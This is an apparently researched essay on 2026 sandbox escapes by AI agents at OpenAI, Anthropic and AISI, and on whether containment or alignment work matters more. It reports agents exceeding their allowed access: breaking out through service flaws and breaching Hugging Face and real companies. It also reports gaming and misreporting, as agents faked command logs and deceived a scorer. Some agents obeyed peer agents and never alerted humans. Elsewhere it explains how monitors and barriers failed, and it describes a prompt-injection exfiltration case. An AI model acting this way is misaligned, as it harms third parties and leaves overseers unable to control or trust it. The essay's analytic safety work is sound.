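# Whether AI sandbox escapes should change the balance between containment and alignment work

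## What containment and alignment do, and what it means to prioritise one

AI developers have two broad ways to keep a system from doing harm. They can limit what it is able to reach (containment) or shape what it tries to do (alignment). Most do some of both. How much of each to do became a pressing question in the summer of 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted on real computer systems that no tester had meant them to touch. Some researchers concluded that barriers cannot keep up as AI systems become more capable, so safety must eventually depend on what the systems are motivated to do. Others concluded that the developers had built their barriers badly, and that good ones would still give them more time.

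An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so that it can run commands, read the results and continue for many steps without human intervention. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an agent can run code without affecting anything outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's own sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. Suppose a developer puts an agent in a sandbox without internet access and asks it to make a broken program pass a set of tests. Suppose also that one of the tests needs a file that exists only online, and the developer has not noticed. The agent then cannot finish the task as set.

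Something similar happened at OpenAI on 8 May 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files that the sandbox blocked. The agent kept trying for a long time and attempted to get out of the sandbox through one of the few services it could reach, but failed.

Containment means any measure that limits what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever the system is trying to do. In the programming example, the measures are the sandbox, the rule that blocks network traffic, and the developer's decision to keep passwords out of the agent's environment. Alignment means that the system pursues what its developers intend and respects the limits they set. The word also refers to the work of achieving this. An aligned agent would report the missing file and stop. Anthropic's *How we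 contain Claude across products* distinguishes what an agent can do, which barriers determine, from what it tends to do, which training and instructions can influence but not guarantee.

Monitoring means watching an agent's actions, or the reasoning it writes out as it works, to notice and stop harmful behaviour. A monitor that can block an action or end a run is a form of containment, because it limits what the agent affects. A monitor that only raises alerts doesn't limit the agent unless someone intervenes to stop it. The technology blogger Martin Alderson makes this point about an alert at OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff investigated the alert, traced the activity to the right test, and let it continue.

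The phrase "without internet access" can describe the sandbox or set a rule. An agent that is told only that it has no access, and then finds a working connection, may decide that the connection is part of the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access".

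### Three events that share the name "escape"

In the broad sense, an escape is any case of an AI system acting outside its intended boundary, whether it broke a barrier or there was none in place. Anthropic uses "sandbox escape" more narrowly, for cases in which a model exploits a flaw, and calls an opening left by mistake a misconfiguration. The broad sense is convenient for counting incidents, but it makes them harder to learn from because it groups events that are evidence of quite different things.

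Suppose the agent in the example finds and exploits an unknown flaw in the software that enforces the network block. The barrier existed but was weaker than its builders believed, at least against this agent. The agent has also taken steps that make little sense except as a way around a limit, which is fairly strong evidence that it does not treat the limit as binding. It is much weaker evidence that the agent wanted freedom for its own sake. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through previously unknown vulnerabilities, and the company says they were looking for the answers to their test. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend.

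Suppose instead that someone forgot to switch the network off, and the agent tries an address and gets a reply. We learn a good deal about whether anyone checked the setup, but nothing about how strong the barrier would have been, since there was none. The agent's motives are also harder to infer in this case, and Anthropic changed its mind about those of its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models, after being told they had no internet access, had used an open path and got into the systems of three organisations. The company judged this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

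In a later assessment, Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers had replayed the runs from chosen points, altering the evidence in front of the model. Claude Mythos 5, which had maintained that the internet around it was simulated, kept taking offensive actions when the researchers made the simulation less plausible, and stopped only when given unambiguous proof that the internet was real. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company. It engaged that target, if only to read from it, in about 69% of unaltered replays and in about 67% when the researchers added a record showing a long-established business. The figure fell to about 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator explicitly prohibited access. An agent's use of a gap in containment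 is therefore weak evidence of its motives on its own, but it can reveal a lot with this sort of follow-up.

The last possibility is that the agent misuses traffic that the sandbox permits. For example, a developer might let the agent fetch software from one approved site, and the agent might send data out through that site. The barrier works as configured, but it permits more than its builders realised. An outside party disclosed a case of this kind in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office product. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to send a user's files to a stranger's account, over a connection that the product needs to work. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Claude was following planted instructions, so the case shows that it could be tricked more than that it had any purpose of its own.

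AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The legal news service Out-Law reports that internet access was a "deliberate part" of the test, so the incident is not evidence about the strength of a barrier. Nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. On motives, the incident therefore supports the claim that some agents will act against strangers when no rule forbids it, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that they would defy a rule they had received.

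### Four factors in a harmful escape

A simple product keeps these pieces apart:

*expected harmful escapes = number of runs × attempt rate × chance that the barriers fail given an attempt × chance that the response comes too late*

The attempt rate is the share of runs in which a system takes steps that would cross its boundary, knowingly or not. An agent that accidentally crosses an unsecured boundary therefore counts as making an attempt, and the barrier failure rate in that case is one. In an invented example, a laboratory runs its agent 100,000 times. One run in 100 includes an attempt, the barriers fail against one attempt in 50, and the response comes too late half the time. That gives 1,000 attempts, 20 breaches and 10 harmful escapes. Halving the number of runs or any of the three rates would leave five harmful escapes, if the other terms stayed the same. Whether to prioritise alignment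 or containment therefore depends on the resources needed to halve each term and on whether doing so changes the others.

Alignment work affects the attempt rate, barriers affect the chance of failure, and monitoring affects the chance of a late response, provided that somebody has the authority to act on an alert. Developers choose the number of runs, and can reduce it to zero by pausing. This matching of work to factors is only approximate. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the tendency can drop more than a hundredfold, without retraining, when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public product. OpenAI's technical report calls these experiments preliminary, but they suggest that the attempt rate depends on the model's setting as well as the model itself.

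The response term is also easy to misjudge, because it should be measured from when the agent acts rather than from when someone discovers the incident. AISI contained its incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, which is quick, but by then the agents had already acted on real targets. OpenAI estimates, in retrospect, that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

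The product is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the terms before it. It misleads when the terms are measured separately, under convenient conditions, and then multiplied. A barrier that stops 99 tries in 100 fails 1% of the time against an agent that tries once, but about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) against an agent that makes 100 independent tries. Persistence can also turn a run with no attempts into one with many. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities for unwanted actions. According to IT Brief New Zealand's summary of OpenAI's account, earlier systems tended to stop when they met the limits of the sandbox, but the newer model kept trying and in about an hour found a weakness that its predecessors had not. Its persistence raised both the attempt rate and the chance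 that the barrier would fail.

Barriers can lead models to try to get around them, as the missing file does in the programming example. In the test behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board while looking for ways out. This is why Anthropic now asks its testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it.

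Monitoring depends on the other terms too. When Anthropic tried one set of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, they failed to flag the attempt because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the surroundings as simulated. The bias that helped produce the attempt therefore also weakened the monitoring, although Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour. Isolation can also interfere with monitoring. Business customers found that the virtual machine confining Claude Cowork prevented their security software from seeing inside it.

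### Safety without alignment, and alignment without safety

If the barrier term were exactly zero, the system would be safe without alignment, because it could not act on any dangerous aims it had. Perfect isolation may be achievable by sealing the computer, cutting every connection, never looking at the output, and destroying the machine afterwards. But nobody would pay for that, because people build agents to use what they produce. In the programming example, the developer wants the repaired program back, and by running it on a real machine she takes something the agent made out of the sandbox.

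Alignment researchers who argue this way conclude that containment either severely limits a system's usefulness or leaves an opening for its useful output. They add that strict isolation at one laboratory does nothing to contain systems at a less careful one. Researchers in the field of AI control reply that developers can get valuable work from a system they do not trust if they confine it to a narrow kind of output and have weaker but more trusted models inspect that output before it leaves. One of the main points of dispute is whether this will stay true as systems become more capable.

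Alignment without safety is the reverse case, in which the system tries to do what its developers intend but harm results anyway. The agent might repair the program clumsily and leave a flaw that lets a thief in. The instructions might also be bad. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmless-looking prompt that contained a buried request to send out secret credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have complied too, and that only limits on the environment could have prevented the leak. Definitions of alignment can obscure the difference between aims and results. Under the heading of alignment, Anthropic's safety roadmap includes ensuring that models "do not autonomously cause harm", which concerns results as much as aims.

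The two properties are still closely related. A system that is sincerely trying to help can help find its own mistakes, which is a reason to expect most progress on safety to come from alignment. Good sandboxes are still useful on that view, because a system's motives are unsettled during training, when developers are trying to shape them before the system becomes able to escape.

### Four things "prioritise" can mean

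A call to prioritise alignment may mean that, over some years, alignment should receive more money, staff and computing power in total than containment. It may instead mean that alignment should receive the next unit of spending. These claims differ because extra money may achieve little in a field that is already well funded. The call may also be about which work should come first, or about what a developer must show before training a model further or releasing it.

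Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows how these can differ. It regards its incidents as failures of alignment as well as of operations, yet it fixed containment and monitoring first. In the spring, before the incidents came to light, it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It restarted external cybersecurity tests once its partners had agreed to practices that are mostly containment and monitoring, such as verifying the sandbox before every test. OpenAI said in late August that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. That makes alignment a condition for proceeding, but it doesn't show whether alignment or containment has the larger budget.

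One person's view can depend on the time frame. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes online as thezvi, thought OpenAI's monitoring of its long-running model was a good thing to do now, but he rejected it as a medium- or long-term answer for models that work around their restrictions whenever they can.

Suppose a laboratory spends $90 million a year on alignment and $10 million on containment, then discovers that nobody checks whether its sandboxes are sealed. It spends its next $1 million on checking them, before it runs another test. It also refuses to release its new model until it has better evidence about how the model behaves when a task turns out to be impossible. This laboratory can consistently prioritise alignment in its total spending and its condition for release, while prioritising containment in its next $1 million of spending and the order of its work.

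## What happened when AI agents left their sandboxes in 2026

The year's longest escape, which also has the fullest public record, ended inside Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has published a timeline of it, and three outside researchers have examined much of what the agents wrote during the escape. Anthropic and AISI have described cases of their own. Readers of these accounts tend to conclude either that the laboratories built their test environments badly or that the agents were willing to do things that no test environment should have to prevent.

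### From a missing file to Hugging Face

On 12 May 2026, four days after the failed attempt involving the spreadsheet, an agent in another OpenAI training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach from its sandbox. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes fetched software packages from the same internal service, so the agent left a note there asking anyone who found the file to upload it. A day later, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. The agents left these notes using login details that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and according to OpenAI they did not need to exploit any vulnerability.

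The package service was connected to the internet so that it could download packages. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them send their own requests to the internet through the service. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and some of the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the service. The staff who looked into the alert of 27 June identified the message board but still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the next alert, on 5 July, did not know about the board or what the traffic between agents meant.

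That alert followed an outage late on 4 July, when the agents overloaded the package service. Responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover, took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and spent two days closing the routes they knew about. Rebuilding the service unintentionally erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The repair removed the flaws OpenAI had found, but agents in separate sandboxes could still reach the same internet-connected service.

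In ExploitGym, the test that mattered, an agent is given software with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out several safeguards: the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, the product instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky commands. It had monitors that read agents' reasoning in many training runs, but did not run them on these evaluations. Some agents were also allowed far more reasoning than any OpenAI customer gets, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox.

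By 8 July the agents had regained internet access through previously unknown flaws and set up a new message board. Most of them ran on an internal research model that had trained during the weeks when the first board and the first leak existed. A smaller number ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. On 9 July an agent took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and the agents used it as a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the public web. Early on 11 July an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return confidential data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. Less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. In all, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets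 and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and it locked the agents out on 13 July. Most of the attack had died down by then. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped together at around 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it had already gone to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

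On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents were meanwhile gaining access to the company's research network. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials there, and that same day agents gained administrator control of a research cluster. Some of them ran on another internal model and had picked up keys that earlier agents had left behind. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

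OpenAI did badly on dwell time, which is how security engineers refer to the time between an intrusion and its discovery. The alert that stopped the tests came 68 days after the first note on the message board and 11 days after the agents regained internet access. Dwell time is slightly misleading here, though, because people at OpenAI had seen part of the activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. Responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

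### What the outside investigators found

METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control systems that may not be trustworthy, had three people at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never appeared on the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly joined in.

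Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They had also read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would go through their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They then looked for ways to deceive that check, and broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how it worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent that simply submitted the computed flag would have passed.

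OpenAI's own account puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online, but the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The investigators used software to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scoring system and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, so most agents had both labels. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

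The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside the task. One added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that paused, writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. When a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent took this as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it counted as social engineering. But in all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no channel for it.

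Several agents also agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the other agents. Others developed ways to fake the record of the commands they ran, intending to fool the automated scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks too, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

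Wijk and colleagues heavily qualify these findings. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and had to use AI agents for most of the reading. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators caught only after some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators also could not rule out that they had lied. Some samples were small. The finding that agents understood their behaviour was unintended comes from classifiers run over 10 to 30 transcripts. The team also could not question the internal research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

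OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in places they marked. OpenAI and the investigators also agreed the scope in advance, leaving out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore has independent evidence about the agents' conduct, but most of what it knows about the state of the barriers comes from OpenAI and advisers it engaged, such as the security company CrowdStrike.

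### Anthropic's cases and the AISI test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes an earlier escape, in which a simulated user told a previous version of the model to get out of a secured sandbox and message the researcher running the evaluation. The model did both, gaining broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a few services. It then posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*. The escape is good evidence about capability, but not about whether the model would defy a limit, since the tester wanted it to get out. The posting is slight evidence of a tendency to go further than asked.

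Anthropic found its more serious cases only after OpenAI's announcement, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found break-ins at three organisations. The break-ins involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April. All took place in exercises from Irregular, an outside testing firm, after a misunderstanding between the two companies left the machines connected to the internet. Claude had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

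The three models involved behaved differently once they reached real systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It collected credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but that realisation never led it to stop. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

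Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Early in the run, it had noted that this would be a real attack on the real internet, and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that its surroundings were simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude took that company's credentials and used them to get further in.

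The most recent of the three, an internal research model, scanned roughly 9,000 targets after failing to reach its assigned one, and broke into one company's application. The model then determined that the machine was unconnected to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped without being told to.

Anthropic said this pattern would fit newer models behaving better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. The warning is sound because each model faced a different exercise. Another reason for caution is that Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, was still hard to stop in Anthropic's later replays.

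The unsanctioned activity at AISI ran from 25 to 28 July, beginning four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on the 28th. AISI had given the agents internet access and, to measure the models' full ability, had disabled some of their cybersecurity safeguards. Scientific American reports that two of the seven models tested took all 19 unsanctioned actions, with Mythos 5 taking 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol taking two in a single run. In the sequence that most troubled AISI, Mythos 5 tried to get its code past the human maintainer of a real software project. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

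The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and left behind accounts that later agents could reuse, much as OpenAI's agents left keys for their successors. AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known real-world harm.

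These are the cases with detailed public accounts. According to The Decoder, METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report.

| Case | State of the barrier | Reason to know it was outside | Who detected it | After how long | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview test, disclosed in April | In place; the model broke it on request | Yes, escape was the task | The researcher, from the model's message | Not applicable | Method posted on public websites |
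| OpenAI's package service, May to July | In place, but with a shared service that agents could misuse | Yes, the sandbox blocked the internet | An internal team, then security staff | About the same time as the first internet access, but the runs went on | Outage of the service |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Partly repaired; agents used unknown flaws | Yes, many wrote that it was out of scope | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About two days to the lockout; nine days until OpenAI made the connection | Code run on 41 production workers; credentials and private code taken |
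| Claude Opus 4.7 | Open by mistake | Told it had no internet, but recognised the company as real | Anthropic's review | Up to about three months | Credentials taken; several hundred rows of data exposed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Open by mistake | Told it had no internet; considered that the target was real, then dismissed the idea | The registry removed the package; Anthropic's review found the cause | About an hour for the package; up to about three months for the cause | Package ran on 15 systems; one company's credentials taken |
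| Anthropic's internal research model | Open by mistake | Told it had no internet; later recognised the target as real and stopped | Anthropic's review | Up to about three months | Access to one company's application |
| AISI, July | None; internet access was deliberate | Access was allowed, and nobody had said what was prohibited | AISI's security team | Up to about three days | None known |

### Bad engineering or bad motives

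Much of what went wrong at OpenAI also happens in ordinary break-ins, and one can object to it without a theory of AI systems' goals. Many sandboxes shared one set of login details and one internet-connected service. The monitors did not cover the riskiest tests. Staff saw the warning signs and let the runs continue, and OpenAI resumed testing two days after discovering an administrator-level takeover.

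The engineering diagnosis fits Anthropic's cases even better. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its initial judgement, that these were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, is a milder version of the same diagnosis. AISI's case involved no technical barrier that could have been badly built, so the fault there lay in the rules and supervision.

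OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, which complicates this diagnosis. The agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about, and they did it again a day after the tests resumed. Someone who blames the engineering can answer that unknown flaws are a normal hazard, and that a good design doesn't rely on one vulnerable service to keep thousands of agents off the internet. OpenAI drew the same lesson and called for several overlapping, independent controls. But someone who doubts containment can point to the second escape and ask how many such repairs a laboratory would have to get right.

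Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. The argument from motives rests on what the investigation found about the agents' reasoning. A flaw in the package service explains how the agents reached the internet, but not why about 700 of them attacked a company that many knew to be out of scope, or why none of the agents on the board tried to tell a human. Better containment would have kept the agents in without changing their motives.

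"Bad motives" can suggest too much. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. Anthropic saw no evidence in its own cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The agents at OpenAI were willing to treat other people's property as a means to a test score. The self-sacrifice on the message board is harder to explain that way, because an agent that ruins its own task for its peers isn't maximising its own score. The investigators also thought that agents may have treated one another's requests and assignments as instructions. One researcher noted that training in collaboration could explain this, but the question was outside the investigation's scope.

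Clear rules may restrain agents better than the OpenAI case suggests. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 stopped engaging its target altogether in replays where the operator explicitly prohibited access. OpenAI's agents spent days getting round their instructions, but those instructions covered how to solve the task, with failure as the penalty, and did not ban touching other people's systems outright. OpenAI's later experiments with its product instructions and software suggest that its agents might have respected a plainer rule too. If so, part of the "motives" problem was a failure to tell the agents what was off limits, which is easy to fix. Relying on this would be a mistake, though, given how readily an agent on the board accepted another agent's "GO" as authorisation.

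The Anthropic cases mostly support the engineering diagnosis of how the models got out, while what Opus 4.7 did after getting out supports the diagnosis from motives. The AISI test is more relevant to motives than to barriers. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for both diagnoses, which may be why each side cites it. Both can be true, because an attack needed an opening and an agent willing to use it. The two sides disagree about which of these the laboratories can more dependably remove.

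None of the incidents can settle that, because none of them tested containment at full strength. In the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic and in the AISI test, the testers had switched off at least some of the safeguards that protect released products. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, when it had already used what it learned to make the monitors better at spotting exactly this behaviour. The agents were also easy to follow, because they wrote out their plans and left well over a million entries in a service that OpenAI controlled. These cases don't show how well the same monitors would detect agents that tried to hide from people.

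These incidents don't show how common such behaviour is, either. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006 and AISI found ten in 122, but AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while in many of Anthropic's runs Claude may never have come near an open connection. Both figures also come from hacking exercises, where the task itself is to break into something, but agents doing ordinary work have misbehaved too. In May, the first OpenAI agents to probe the package service and leave notes in it were trying to fill in a spreadsheet and find a protein file.

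## The argument that containment will fail, so safety must rest on alignment

OpenAI can rebuild a package service, and Anthropic can check its network connections before every test. The case against relying on containment does not depend on mistakes like these, and most of it is older than either company. It has five premises:

1. Every barrier that people can build in practice has defects they have not discovered.
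2. AI systems are getting better at finding such defects faster than defenders are removing them.
3. A badly motivated system will use that skill to get past its barriers.
4. A system cannot do useful work without some opening to the outside world.
5. Nobody can undo a sufficiently bad escape.

The conclusion is that safety in the long run depends on alignment. The first four premises imply that some system will eventually get out, and the fifth explains why that could be worse than an ordinary break-in. "Badly motivated" covers any system that treats a barrier as an obstacle to its goal, even if the system isn't malicious and the goal is only a test score.

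### From the AI-box game to a "losing battle"

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought developers could seal a powerful AI inside hardware that had only a text channel to its programmers. He accepted that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but he thought a "transhuman" AI would persuade the programmers to release it. No such AI existed, so he offered to play the part. He would chat privately with a doubter, the gatekeeper, for at least two hours, and pay $10 if the gatekeeper did not let him out. He played once that March and again in July, when the stake was $20, and both gatekeepers released him.

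Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote up afterwards, the person playing the AI may not offer real bribes, and the AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it knowingly. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the full two hours but can refuse throughout. Neither player may reveal what was said. Yudkowsky fairly described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence", and he later lost two of three further games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is another player's account of giving in. The games suggest that a person who can open the box is an unreliable last barrier. They are weak evidence of what a machine could do, and no evidence about technical escapes, which the rules did not count. One of Yudkowsky's examples of such an escape was a gatekeeper granting "input-only" internet access through which the AI can still send requests, which is quite close to what went wrong with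 OpenAI's package service 24 years later. Persuasion mattered much less in 2026. When Claude Mythos 5 tried to get its code past a software maintainer, the maintainer turned it down.

The philosopher David Chalmers was at first more hopeful about containment. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog post about a talk he gave that year, he thought simulated evolution was the most likely route to intelligence beyond the human level. He also thought it was the safest, because the evolving systems would live in a virtual world that people created and monitored. The "singularity" is a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, and a leakproof one would take place entirely inside the simulation.

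When Chalmers published the argument the following year, he had concluded that a leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. People create such a system to learn something from it, and as soon as they look at it, information gets out. A superintelligence that knew about its makers could work out what would persuade them. It would not need to talk to them if it had read enough human writing to predict how they would react to what they observed. The makers would therefore have to stop information leaking in as well as out. Even then, Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed.

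He was less pessimistic about systems at or somewhat above the human level. He expected that people could observe these systems for at least an initial period without handing over control, and he still recommended building AI in virtual worlds. But this reassurance depended on conditions that today's language models don't meet, because they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and people talk to them all day.

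Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard vocabulary. His terms "capability control" and "motivation selection" correspond roughly to containment and alignment. According to John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom thought physical isolation was simple but liable to have subtle weaknesses. An AI with no network connection might send radio signals by moving electrons around in its own processor. A metal enclosure could block the signals, but only if the builders had thought of it. Restricting information could also fail, because somebody has to read the AI's answers and a clever AI could manipulate that person. Bostrom also discussed tripwires, which shut a project down if the system probes its boundary, gains a worrying ability or shows suspicious changes in its internal processing. He worried that developers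 would lose patience with tripwires that kept halting their work. OpenAI's quick restart of its tests in July is the sort of thing he had in mind.

Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, and he thought developers needed their methods in place before a system reached that level. For the long run, he wanted methods of shaping a system's values (motivation selection). The encyclopaedia article *AI capability control* gives the usual reading of his position, that limits on capability at best supplement motivation selection.

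Cotra applies the argument to systems that may be months away. After helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, she said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that developers can harden their sandboxes, but in six months their agents will be much more capable and, if their motivations are the same, will try as hard as they can to find holes. She wants a new science of training and minimum standards for every laboratory, so that models no longer have a motive to cheat.

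Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Bostrom could all grant that containment might work for a while, because they were worried about minds far beyond our own. Cotra expects it to fail much sooner, because the agents she studied needed only software flaws and persistence to get out, not superhuman persuasion or intelligence. Her claim depends heavily on the second and third premises, for which the older writers had little evidence.

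### Defects, and who finds them first

Few security engineers would dispute that containment built from ordinary equipment will fail. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays a tester's report that a version of GPT-5.6 built for cybersecurity work repeatedly escaped from an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer. The tester said such machines have too much "attack surface", code that an agent can reach and probe. Even giving the machine a display adds to it.

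A comment under Schneier's post quotes a more encouraging part of the same test. The tester also ran the agent against a virtual machine whose makers had kept it small for security. The agent froze the computer but did not escape, although the tester thought it might have with more time. Both machines presumably had undiscovered defects, so the first premise is true of both, but the agent escaped from only one. A defect matters only if an agent can reach it and has time to find it. For very small pieces of software, engineers can sometimes prove that whole classes of defect are absent.

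Some of the defects that matter are already publicly known. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who set out to assess the dispute about sandboxes, points out in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it left in place an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. His example supports both sides. A more careful company would have installed the fix, but if a company with OpenAI's money leaves known flaws unfixed, it is hard to be confident about the unknown ones.

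The best evidence for the second premise is in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI estimates how long hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

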